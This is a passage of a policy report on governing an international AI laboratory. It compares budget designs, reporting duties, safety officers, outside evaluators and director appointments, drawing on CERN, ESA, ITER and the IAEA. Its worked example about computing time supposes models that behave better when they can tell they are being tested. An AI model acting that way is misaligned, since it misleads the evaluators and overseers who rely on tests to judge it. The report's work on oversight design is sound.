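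**An independent scientific board could choose the projects.** Its members would know more than the delegates and would not owe their jobs to the director. But the LEP committees show that experts can fail to decide when the evidence is unclear and the stakes are high, which is when the laboratory needs a decision. Scientists also have interests of their own. Some LEP physicists saw an extra year as their last chance at a great discovery. Many leading AI researchers work for, or own shares in, companies that would compete with the laboratory.

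Neither CERN nor ESA gives independent scientists final authority over its main programmes. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee only makes recommendations, and governments fill the seats on ESA's science committee. An AI laboratory that gave this power to a board of independent scientists would have no precedent at either organisation. At a minimum, the board would need an odd number of voting members and a rule for what happens when they don't reach a decision. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a variation in which programme directors choose much of the work, but they would answer to the Executive Director, so the proposal belongs with the mission-and-budget design.

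### Dividing 100 units of computing time

A made-up example makes the differences easier to see. A laboratory has seven member states and 100 units of computing time for the year. The council gives 60 units to the core programme, 24 to work that member governments have requested, and 16 to a reserve that the director can allocate without asking. Council decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all members, which means five.

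By the end of June, the laboratory has used half of the core units and half of the requested units, leaving 30 core units and 12 requested ones. The director has spent 4 reserve units and has 12 left. Then a team finds that models trained with the laboratory's main method behave better when they can tell someone is testing them. A proper study needs 20 units before December, and the council next meets in October.

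If the council approves each project, the director can start the study with the 12 reserve units. The other 8 have to come from approved projects, so the director must wait until October and then win five votes. Three governments that like the existing projects can block the move, leaving the study with 12 units. If the council also controlled the reserve, the study could not start before October.

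If the director works within a set mission and budget, the director takes 12 units from the reserve and 8 from less urgent core work, and the whole study starts in July. This leaves the core programme with 22 units for the rest of the year. With an independent board, the study starts with the 12 reserve units and gets the other 8 once a majority of the board agrees, which might take a week. If the board splits as the LEP committees did, the old plan stays in place.

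Two other events test the designs differently. In September, five governments decide they want 8 core units for tools their own ministries can use. In November, a researcher has a promising idea for weather forecasting, which lies outside the laboratory's mission. The table is based on the assumptions that the mandate fixes the budget shares until the end of the year in the second design, and that the board has to respect the mission in the third.

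| | Council approves each project | Mission, budget and prohibited work | Independent board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety study needs 20 units in July** | 12 at once, 8 more if five governments agree in October | All 20 at once | 12 at once, 8 more when the board agrees |
| **Five governments want 8 core units in September** | They can take them in October | They wait for next year's budget | They have to persuade the board |
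| **New idea outside the mission in November** | Five governments can approve it | Five governments must first widen the mission | Five governments must first widen the mission |

The mission-and-budget design does best in July and September but no better than project approval in November. It also relies on the director to notice the problem in July and care about it. A director embarrassed by the finding could leave the reserve untouched. The council might therefore give the head of safety a right to claim part of the reserve, perhaps 5 of its 16 units, for studies the director declined to fund.

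On balance, the second design looks best for a laboratory that competes with private companies, with two additions. The council should approve any single training run above a set size, say 20 units. If a unit is a million chip-hours, this would cover the earlier example of a 90-day run on 10,000 chips, but not a safety study made up of many small experiments. An independent board should also publish an opinion on the director's choices twice a year, but should not be able to block them. If the laboratory has a monopoly, the council should set a much lower threshold.

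The council would also need to see where the computing time goes. CERN's council learned in 2001 that an approved budget was little use without figures comparing spending with progress. A short quarterly report could list the units each project has used, what it has finished and what the director has moved since the last report. If the council can't make sense of the figures, it can freeze 5 of next year's 100 units until the director explains the figures.

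## Protecting the director's freedom to report unwelcome findings

A director can report figures on computing time at little risk, but will find it harder to tell seven governments that the new model can break into their banks, or that it can't do what a minister has promised. IAEA directors have delivered unwelcome news to governments for decades. In Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025, war began less than two weeks after the director reported on the country.

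### Findings and judgments

The IAEA Statute requires the director to pass the inspectors' report to the Board, which decides whether a breach occurred. If it finds one, the Board tells the state to correct it and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's penalties are mild. It can suspend nuclear assistance or ask for equipment back, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

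In practice, directors describe what a state did and leave the Board to decide whether to call it non-compliance, even though the Statute also makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance". This division of roles protects the inspectors, because a government that dislikes the verdict has to argue with other governments. It also lets the Board be lenient without disputing the evidence.

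The same arrangement gives influence to a director who has little formal power. Most of the 35 governments on the Board can't check what is inside an Iranian warehouse, so they rely heavily on what the director tells them. The Board can order a report and set its topics and deadline, but it can't supply the findings. The director's wording also matters, because an inspector can truthfully report "no evidence" after either searching everywhere or never getting inside.

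### ElBaradei and Iraq

In late 2002 and early 2003 the US government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It pointed to aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and to reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The Security Council had sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which required them to report directly to the Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, could therefore report his findings to the Council without going through the IAEA's Board.

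On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy appeared to be for rockets, and the documents behind the claim that it had sought uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had held copies of those documents since the previous October but gave them to the agency only in February.

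Nine days later, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

ElBaradei's independence kept the agency from endorsing a false claim, but it did not stop the war. On 17 March, the United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution. The inspectors' reports may have lost them votes, though France had already threatened a veto.

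ElBaradei was less careful in January, when he told the Security Council that a few more months of inspections would be "a valuable investment in peace". He was probably right, but whether to wait was the governments' decision. He could have just told them how long his inspectors needed.

### Grossi and Iran

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has run the agency since 2019. In November 2024 the Board asked him for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear work, due by March or "at the latest by spring 2025", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). He delivered it on 31 May. He had some choice over the date, but delaying the report until late summer would have meant disobeying the Board.

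The IAEA concluded that Iran had hidden nuclear material and activities at three places that had been part of a secret, organised programme until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) noted that much of this was already known, but that the conclusions were more definitive than before. In *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the Arms Control Association, an American research group, found clear evidence of violations in the report but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

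The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution based on the report. They told the Board that the report "speaks for itself", according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, MyJoyOnline reported. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

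### Tehran's charge and Grossi's defence

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board on the day of the vote that the report had confirmed "the absence of any evidence" of non-compliance or of diversion to weapons. He argued that the resolution was therefore "legally flawed" (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*, 2025). The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, makes a similar argument about diversion. This argument is legally weak, because Iran had a duty to declare its nuclear material and could break that duty without building a bomb.

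Tehran has a better case about emphasis. The preamble to the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites conclusions by Grossi or his agency in five paragraphs. None mentions the lack of evidence for a current secret programme. A few days into the bombing, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and Iran's foreign ministry replied that this came too late. The sponsors wrote the resolution, so they were responsible for the omission. But a director who sees members quoting a report selectively should have the right to correct them before they vote.

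Tehran has also accused Grossi of giving the United States and Israel sensitive information about its sites, according to the Savage Minds blog post *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. That would be a grave breach, since the Statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information. But the accusation proves little by itself, because it comes from the state under inspection.

A more reasonable worry is that Grossi was acting as both inspector and mediator. He told the Board on 9 June that he had been working "closely and intensively" with Tehran and Washington to support their negotiations (IAEA, 2025). A mediator has to keep both governments talking, which is harder if he may also have to report findings that one of them hates. His candidacy for UN Secretary-General, which required the support of the Security Council's permanent members, gave critics another reason to doubt him.

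In Grossi's defence, it was the Board that ordered the report and declared Iran non-compliant. The EU (2025) called his work "professional, independent and impartial", though two of the resolution's four sponsors are EU members. Soldier of the Pen's *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), written by a long-serving member of the agency's safeguards staff, calls Iran's accusations unjustified. That author knows how the inspectors work but is hardly neutral about them.

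The report and the vote probably did not cause the strikes. An air campaign of that size takes months to prepare, and the United States was already pulling staff out of the region when the Board met. The vote may still have made the bombing easier to justify. On the available evidence, the charge that Grossi distorted his findings looks weak, but his critics have a stronger case when they object to an inspector acting as a go-between.

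### Iran since the strikes

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. In November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement in response, as Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. According to a text of Grossi's latest report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the resolution also required him to report before every regular Board meeting and specified what the reports must cover, down to the chemical form of the uranium.

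A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it did so nearly 15 months after the finding. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three earlier deferrals. Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any sanctions, so the Security Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

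The Board needs only a majority of those voting, so abstentions don't count. The 2025 finding got 19 votes, a follow-up in June 2026 got 21 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), and the referral got 23. CERN and ESA require two-thirds of all members to dismiss a director. On the 35-member Board that would be 24 votes, so all three resolutions would have failed, the referral by one vote. A council that needs such a majority to act on a bad finding will often do nothing.

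In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen it, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

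Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency can no longer account for it. Grossi has said he can't conclude that no material was diverted, and he has asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

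The two sides remain far apart. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*).

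Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack a nuclear facility and that doing so violates international law. Iran evidently doesn't count this as condemnation. If he condemned Israel and the United States by name, he might get his inspectors back into the country. But he would also be judging members himself, as Iran accuses him of doing in its own case.

### What members can still withhold

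A government that can't dictate a finding can make it harder to reach, as Iran has done by refusing access. Members can also agree to leave a subject alone. From 2015 to 2018, while a nuclear deal was in effect, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) paused its investigation of Iran's covert work, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

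The agency has no spies, and the Statute leaves each member to judge what information would be "helpful" to share. Members with good intelligence services can therefore influence where inspectors look. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israel had its own reasons for doing so, but inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles, and the warehouse became one of the three sites in Grossi's report. The Niger documents, by contrast, supported a false claim, and ElBaradei avoided repeating it only because his staff checked them.

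Money gives members a less visible form of influence. All of them must pay towards the regular budget, but voluntary contributions cover extra work, including part of the monitoring under the 2015 deal. The Statute gives donors little formal control, because it puts their money in a general fund whose use the Board and the General Conference decide, but a donor can still attach conditions or give nothing the next year. Compulsory payments aren't entirely safe either. The United States suspended its participation in the agency in 1982, after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and returned the following year.

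The Board also controls publication. Grossi's May 2025 report remained officially confidential until the Board released it, although journalists had already seen it. Before the release, Iran's foreign ministry posted two rebuttals on its website, while Grossi could not publish his evidence. A director who annoys a powerful member also risks losing the job. Washington, for example, opposed a third term for ElBaradei after their dispute over Iraq.

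### Reporting on one's own laboratory

Unlike the IAEA's head, the director of a joint AI laboratory would report on his or her own work, perhaps on a model already promised to ministers. Good results would bring money and a better chance of renewal. The director may also gain by exaggerating a danger, for example to get a larger safety budget or hold back a model from a rival team.

The members would have mixed motives too. A security service might want to keep quiet about a software flaw the model had found, so that it could use the flaw before anyone fixed it. A minister defending a budget might want the model to sound more capable than it is. Every government on an AI laboratory's council would be a part-owner of the model it was judging, whereas most members of the IAEA's Board had no stake in Iran's centrifuges when they judged Iran.

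A clause in the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to examine the agency's own operations for safety and for diversion of nuclear material, and requires the agency to correct any failure "forthwith", but it doesn't require anyone to tell the Board. If an AI laboratory copied this clause, the director could find a dangerous fault, judge it minor and fix it badly without the council hearing about it.

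A better rule would start by requiring each report to state whether the staff tested for a capability and found it, tested and did not find it, or could not test properly. The report should also say how much effort they put in. Two engineers who tried for an afternoon and twenty biologists who tried for a month could both report "no evidence that the model can help design a pathogen," but only the biologists' finding would mean much.

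### Three ways to check the director

The director should have a duty to report to all members at once. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that runs the members' power grids. If the director warns the host government first, the host can repair its own grid and perhaps exploit the flaw in someone else's. Telling every member within the same hour prevents this. The duty also gives the director an easy answer to a minister who wants a delay. The method for exploiting the flaw should stay inside the laboratory, where cleared experts from each member can read it.

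The duty to report covers only what the director knows, so a director who fears a result can put off the test. The mandate should therefore require testing at set points during training and again before any release.

A separate safety officer inside the laboratory hears about failed tests and worried engineers long before any outsider does. Requiring the council's consent to dismiss the officer is not enough protection if the officer's reports pass through the director. At the IAEA, the internal oversight office reports to the director, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*. That arrangement may be fine for investigating staff misconduct, but it would be a poor way to tell the council that the director has ignored a dangerous result.

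The safety officer should send findings to the council and the director at the same time. The director could attach a reply but not edit the findings. The officer would need a reserved share of computing time and a fixed number of staff. Even then, the officer might be reluctant to embarrass colleagues or end a project that the whole laboratory had worked on for a year.

Outside evaluators are the best check on a director who wants good news, because their careers don't depend on the laboratory's success. But most people who know enough about advanced models to test them work for governments or for companies that may compete with the laboratory. Evaluators from several countries would be harder for one member to influence. Multi-year contracts funded by compulsory contributions would let them criticise the laboratory without losing next year's work.

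Evaluators also need direct access to the model. Suppose the safety officer and the evaluators would each miss a dangerous capability 30% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it only 9% of the time. If the evaluators only review tests that the laboratory chose and ran, they will tend to miss what the safety officer misses, and both could miss the capability close to 30% of the time.

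Two checks will also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly indicates a danger 10% of the time, at least one will do so in about 19% of cases. An adverse finding should therefore go to the council at once and may justify a pause, but it shouldn't cancel the model automatically.

A laboratory should have all three checks. The reporting duty costs almost nothing. If the members will pay for only one of the other two, they should choose the outside evaluators, because a director can pressure an employee in ways that no contract will prevent.

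The laboratory would also depend on members for intelligence, as the IAEA does. A security service might tell the director that a foreign group has stolen a model, or that some of a model's answers about chemistry are more dangerous than they look. The director should show that information to cleared evaluators and mark any conclusion based on it alone.

Publishing a finding should not require a special council vote. The laboratory could publish a summary after 30 days, leaving out dangerous details, unless two-thirds of all members voted to delay it. In a council of seven, any three governments could prevent a delay.

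## Appointing the director and setting the term

A director who tells seven governments that their new model is dangerous may need those governments' votes for a second term a few months later. The way members choose the director, and whether they can extend the appointment, partly determine how frank the director will be.

### Who nominates

Governments nominate the candidates to head the IAEA. Any member state can put names forward, and they need not be its own citizens (Rauf, 2019, *The IAEA*). Rauf, a former senior official there, complains that applicants for mid-level jobs at the agency face a more rigorous selection than applicants for the top one.

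The UN gives the nominating government a stronger hold over its candidate for Secretary-General. The UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025) lets each state nominate one person and withdraw the nomination at any time. The Maldives withdrew its nomination of Virginia Gamba, a former UN official, in 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Campaigning From Within* (2026). A candidate therefore has to keep the nominating government happy even before taking office.

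CERN's council chooses its director-general from a search committee's shortlist. In November 2024 it chose Mark Thomson, who took office in January 2026. Thomson ran the agency that funds particle physics in Britain and had represented Britain on the council. He therefore knew what governments worry about, but he was also well known to the people choosing him. An AI laboratory should require any delegate who applies to be director to leave the council when they apply.

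Campaigns can also involve trading favors for votes. The UN Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system, examined the selection of agency heads in 2009. People told its inspectors that candidates or their governments had offered delegates gifts and tours, and had promised jobs, contracts and donations in return for votes. The report presents these as allegations, so it doesn't establish how common such offers were. The inspectors recommended that governing bodies prohibit them, and Rauf wrote ten years later that the IAEA still hadn't acted on the recommendation.

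An AI laboratory would have attractive things to trade during an appointment, such as early access to a model or a data centre in a minister's constituency. Open applications would help because a good researcher could then apply without a government's backing. It would also help to require each finalist to declare in writing every promise made to a member or a supplier, and to void the appointment if the declaration is false. Any entrepreneur on EFAI's advisory committee who hopes to sell to the laboratory should take no part in choosing its leadership.

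### Promising the post to one country

By December 2003, the governments planning ITER were split over whether to build it at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan. They settled on Cadarache in June 2005, after Euratom offered Japan compensation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists the terms. Euratom would support a Japanese nominee as director, let Japanese suppliers make components worth about 10% of the construction cost, and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution justified. Each side would put €339 million into joint fusion work in Japan.

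The first director was Kaname Ikeda, then Japan's ambassador to Croatia. When he left in 2010, the members extended Japan's privilege of filling the post, and Osamu Motojima succeeded him. After the critical management review of 2013, the council's chair said that the next director wouldn't necessarily be Japanese, Physics Today reported.

The bargain was probably worth making, since without a site there would have been no reactor. But the site couldn't move once building had begun, while the council needed to be free to look elsewhere for a director if the first one struggled. We can't know whether an open search in 2010 would have found someone better than Motojima, but the members had limited themselves to one country's candidates when the project was already in trouble.

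If the founders of an AI laboratory have to promise one country the director's post to get agreement on the site, the promise should cover only the first term and expire automatically. That country could propose three candidates and let the other founders choose among them.

### Whether nationality matters once in office

Governments evidently see value in having a compatriot in charge. Novosad and Werker (2019), in *Who Runs the International System?*, traced the nationalities of the most senior UN Secretariat officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held far more posts than their size would suggest, and countries that invested more in diplomacy also held more of them. These findings don't show what the officials did for their home countries.

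The best evidence on whether a director would favour their home country comes from the European Union. Its agriculture commissioner swears to act independently of any government and manages a large part of EU spending. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, compared each country's share of the EU budget when it supplied that commissioner with its share at other times. Supplying the commissioner raised the share by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year. They found no sign that these countries' shares were already moving differently before the appointment, which makes coincidence less likely.

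One percent of the computing time that EFAI's states plan to supply would be a million chip-hours a year. The comparison with farm spending is loose, because that spending follows old political bargains and fairly few people have held the commissioner's job. Still, the commissioners had sworn an oath of independence, and auditors and rival governments were watching them.

Evidence on ordinary staff is weaker. In *IMF Programs*, Barro and Lee (2005) found that countries with more of their nationals on the International Monetary Fund's professional staff got larger and more frequent loans. Favouritism could explain this, but so could advice from people who know how to write a successful application.

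No comparable study seems to exist for the head of a scientific laboratory. The laboratory should therefore publish each country's share of computing time and contracts, and have the outside assessor check whether any country's share jumps after a change of director. Rauf suggests another precaution for the IAEA, that a director shouldn't appoint compatriots to the director's own office. Motojima's daily meetings with Japanese staff show why that might help.

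### How large a majority

The IAEA's Board has chosen to require a two-thirds majority of those voting to appoint a director, instead of a simple majority. Under the procedure Rauf describes, the 35 members vote in rounds and drop the weakest candidate each time. If neither of the last two candidates has two-thirds after three more rounds, a further ballot identifies the leader. The Board then votes yes or no on the leader and, if the leader fails, on the runner-up. If both fail, the Board discards the list and asks for new nominations, although the same people can stand again.

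In March 2009 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted on a new director general. Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom most industrialised countries supported, led Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa but fell just short of the two-thirds majority he needed. The Board reopened nominations, more candidates entered, and on 2 July Amano won the decisive ballot with 23 votes for, 11 against and one abstention.

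Excluding the abstention, Amano won 23 of 34 votes, or 67.6%. Had the abstaining government voted against him, he would have had 65.7% and lost. Under the CERN and ESA rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, he would have been one vote short. He would also have fallen short if any one of his 23 supporters had switched sides, so each of them could claim to have put him in office.

A director who wins so narrowly may be indebted to supporters. According to a leaked American cable from October 2009, Amano told the US ambassador that he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision. This is the American account of a private conversation, and new directors tell many ambassadors what they want to hear, but it is still an uncomfortable thing for the head of an inspectorate to have said.

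Rauf dislikes the yes-or-no votes on the last two candidates because they give governments time to buy support. He would hold the final rounds without a break and then clear the list. That would reduce bargaining, although delegates sometimes do need to ask their capitals for instructions when their first choice is out.

Requiring every powerful member's consent is slower still. The UN Security Council recommends a Secretary-General by at least nine of 15 votes, with no veto from its permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). It had held ten informal polls by 30 November 2026, a month before António Guterres's term was due to end. In the tenth, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica got 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*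 (2026). Her 11 votes would have been enough to elect her under the rule that CERN and ESA use, which requires two-thirds of all members, or ten of 15.

*UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (Wagenheim, 2026) reports that the UN has no procedure for starting a year without a Secretary-General. The American ambassador has raised the possibility of a caretaker. At an AI laboratory, it must always be clear who may stop a training run, so the mandate should name the deputy who takes over if the council deadlocks over choosing a director, and give that deputy the director's full emergency powers.

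A two-thirds majority of all members is sensible for a first appointment. It prevents a narrow group from installing its favourite and any single government from holding up the choice.

### How long a term

Directors normally serve five years at CERN and ITER and four years at ESA and the IAEA, although the CERN and ESA Conventions do not set a term length.

A council that can choose the length of the director's term can fit it to the work. CERN's council kept Rolf-Dieter Heuer for two years beyond his first five, to the end of 2015. His successor, Fabiola Gianotti, was the first director there to receive a second full term. ESA's council gave Jan Wörner a two-year extension after his first four years. But short extensions require more frequent votes, and at each one a government can ask the director for something in return for its support.

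ESA's next change of director was quick. Wörner announced in 2020 that he would not seek another term, and that December the council chose Josef Aschbacher, the Austrian head of ESA's Earth observation programmes. Wörner left four months before his appointment was due to end, and Aschbacher started on 1 March 2021, less than three months after his selection. The council has since renewed his appointment until early 2029. Austria is a small contributor, so the largest members evidently didn't reserve the post for their own nationals.

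Thomson had more than a year between his selection and his first day at CERN. That suits a laboratory planning a collider for the 2040s. At an AI laboratory, a year is long enough for an outgoing director to commit most of the computing time to projects the successor doesn't want. A handover of three to six months would probably be enough, with the outgoing director consulting the successor on any large training run that starts in the meantime.

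The IAEA Statute doesn't limit how many terms a director can serve. Sigvard Eklund served five and Hans Blix four. The Joint Inspection Unit recommended in 2012 that the agency allow no more than two consecutive terms, mainly to rotate the post between regions and bring in new ideas. Rauf wanted the Board to adopt that limit in 2019.

Campaign promises have been a poor substitute for a written limit. The finalists for IAEA director general in 2009, including Amano, committed themselves to two terms. The Board reappointed him by acclamation in March 2013, according to the IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2013). He began a third term in 2017 anyway, and Rauf says that the Board didn't object. He died in office in 2019.

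### What a renewal vote does to the director

Suppose a member government asks the director to hold back an embarrassing test result until after its election. Refusing is the director's duty, but refusing may cost a vote. A director who thinks only about the next term will give in when

*increase in the chance of renewal × value of another term > cost of giving in.*

The cost includes a bad conscience, harm to the laboratory and the risk that someone finds out.

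Suppose a director values a second five-year term at 100 points and counts giving in to a member state as a loss of 15. If giving in would raise the chance of renewal from 50% to 75%, the expected gain is 25 points, so the director gives in. If it would raise the chance only to 60%, the expected gain is 10 points, so the director refuses. The break-even point is an increase of 15 percentage points.

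If the same director instead has a single, non-renewable eight-year term, giving in can't improve the chance of a second term. The director gains nothing by giving in and still loses 15, so the director refuses any government.

Many directors would refuse on principle, without making this calculation. The formula treats them as people who would lose a great deal by giving in. The rules matter most for a decent but ambitious director who tells themselves that a short delay won't hurt anyone.

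### Who can block a renewal

How much one government can offer the director depends on the voting rule. If the director's giving in changes that government's vote from a certain no to a certain yes, the director's chance of renewal rises by the probability that its vote decides the outcome. The table gives this probability, assuming that all the other members decide independently and that each is either 90% or 80% likely to vote yes. It uses the appointment majority where the treaty has no separate rule for renewal, and assumes that every member of the IAEA's Board votes.

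| Council and rule | Votes needed | Smallest group that can block | Chance one vote decides (others 90% likely to vote yes) | Chance one vote decides (others 80% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER: all 7 members | 7 | 1 | 53% | 26% |
| CERN: two-thirds of all 25 | 17 | 9 | 0.1% | 5% |
| ESA: two-thirds of all 23 | 16 | 8 | 0.4% | 8% |
| IAEA Board: two-thirds of 35 voting | 24 | 12 | under 0.1% | 3% |
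| AI laboratory: two-thirds of all 7 | 5 | 3 | 10% | 25% |
| AI laboratory: majority of all 7 | 4 | 4 | 1% | 8% |

With the earlier values, a director at ITER would give in to a single government in both columns, while a director at CERN would refuse in both. On a seven-member council with a two-thirds rule, the director would refuse when popular (10 is less than 15) but give in when the other governments were a little less happy (25 is more than 15). A council of seven that adopts CERN's majority rule therefore gives its director less protection than CERN's director gets from having 25 members.

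Governments don't really decide independently, because they talk to each other and a large contributor can bring others with it. If three of the seven made the same demand and would all vote no if refused, the director would have no chance of renewal after refusing. Giving in would raise the chance to about 97%, if each of the other four was 80% likely to vote yes, and that difference would outweigh any ordinary reason to refuse.

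ITER could have used its weighted vote to decide whether to renew the director's term. Under the construction-phase rules in the European Commission's proposal, Euratom has three votes, the other six members have one each, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. Euratom would then need one ally to block a renewal. Without Euratom, four members would have to act together to block it.

Past renewals fit this picture fairly well. In 1981 China alone repeatedly vetoed a third term for UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim because it wanted someone from a developing country. The Security Council needed 16 rounds of voting over six weeks to find a replacement, according to Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026). In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other 14 members supported.

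The United States also tried to deny ElBaradei a third term at the IAEA in 2005, after he contradicted its claims about Iraq. It had one of the 35 votes on the agency's Board and would have needed 11 allies to block him. It failed to find a rival candidate, dropped its objection after ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in June, and let the Board reappoint him by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

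Washington's stated reason was that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms, a respectable position that the Joint Inspection Unit later took too. But a term limit looks like punishment when a government proposes it only when it dislikes the director. Rauf, who worked for ElBaradei, calls the episode "political machinations". If the Statute had contained a limit from the start, the motive for applying it would not have been in doubt.

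### Grossi's campaign for the UN's top job

A director who can't be reappointed, or doesn't want to be, still has a career to think about. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, about halfway through his second term as head of the IAEA, which he won in 2023. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could then veto his candidacy while he was still inspecting or reporting on matters they cared about.

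The General Assembly asked candidates holding UN posts to "consider suspending their work" during the campaign. Grynspan said she would step aside from her trade agency. Grossi said he had considered it but had to stay because of his responsibilities, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026). He said he would pay for the campaign himself.

Grossi's critics worry that his current job gives him meetings with powerful ministers that other candidates can't get, and that he might soften a finding. A former UN official, unnamed by PassBlue, imagined Russia telling him to back off over Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces occupy, and Grossi remembering Russia's veto. The official called this speculative and gave no example of it happening. Sam Daws, a former UN official who wants a woman to get the post Grossi is seeking,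 nevertheless described him to PassBlue as "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant".

Iran opposes Grossi's candidacy for the top UN job because of what it calls his silence over the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Iran International's *Iran opposes nuclear chief Grossi for top UN job, faulting war silence* (2025). Grossi says his agency's reports reflect "technical facts, not political judgments", according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*. Iran has no vote on the Security Council, which is part of its diplomats' complaint, so a candidate could gain far more by pleasing Washington than by pleasing Iran.

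Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, probably could not have pleased all five permanent members of the Security Council while running for Secretary-General. Jean Krasno, a political scientist who leads a campaign for a woman Secretary-General, said in March 2026 that he would lose the support of many governments if he backed the war on Iran and might lose that of the United States if he opposed it. Grossi called for restraint. Later that year, Russia and China opposed reporting Iran to the Security Council, a step based largely on his agency's findings.

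His campaign has gone badly. Three permanent members opposed him in the ninth poll, according to Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). Wagenheim reported that he received seven votes for and eight against in the tenth, with three permanent members again opposed. The Council hadn't chosen anyone as of early December, so he could still win, but he would have to change the minds of at least three governments.

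This is weak evidence about whether ambition affected his work. The polls are secret, so nobody outside knows which three governments object or why. If he tried to please the permanent members, he failed, but the attempt could still have changed the wording of a report. His most consequential finding on Iran, in May 2025, came before his nomination, and the Board had ordered it. The case does show that a director's impartiality can be doubted without proof of misconduct, and that doubt alone makes it easier for an inspected state to reject the findings.

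If Grossi loses the race for UN Secretary-General, he can return to full-time work at the IAEA until late 2027, reporting to some of the governments that turned him down. Verfassungsblog's article argues that a defeated candidate should discuss with the new Secretary-General whether staying on is tenable. It also argues that agency heads can't realistically suspend their work, because so much of it depends on their own relations with governments. That may be true of a diplomat like Grossi, but the head of an AI laboratory should already have a deputy who can run it for six months. The mandate should require the director to hand over to that deputy on becoming a candidate for any post that member governments fill.

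### The case against a single term

Ivonne Baki, another candidate for Secretary-General, proposes a single five-year term so that the holder can take hard decisions without worrying about re-election, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. The argument is sound, but single terms also have drawbacks.

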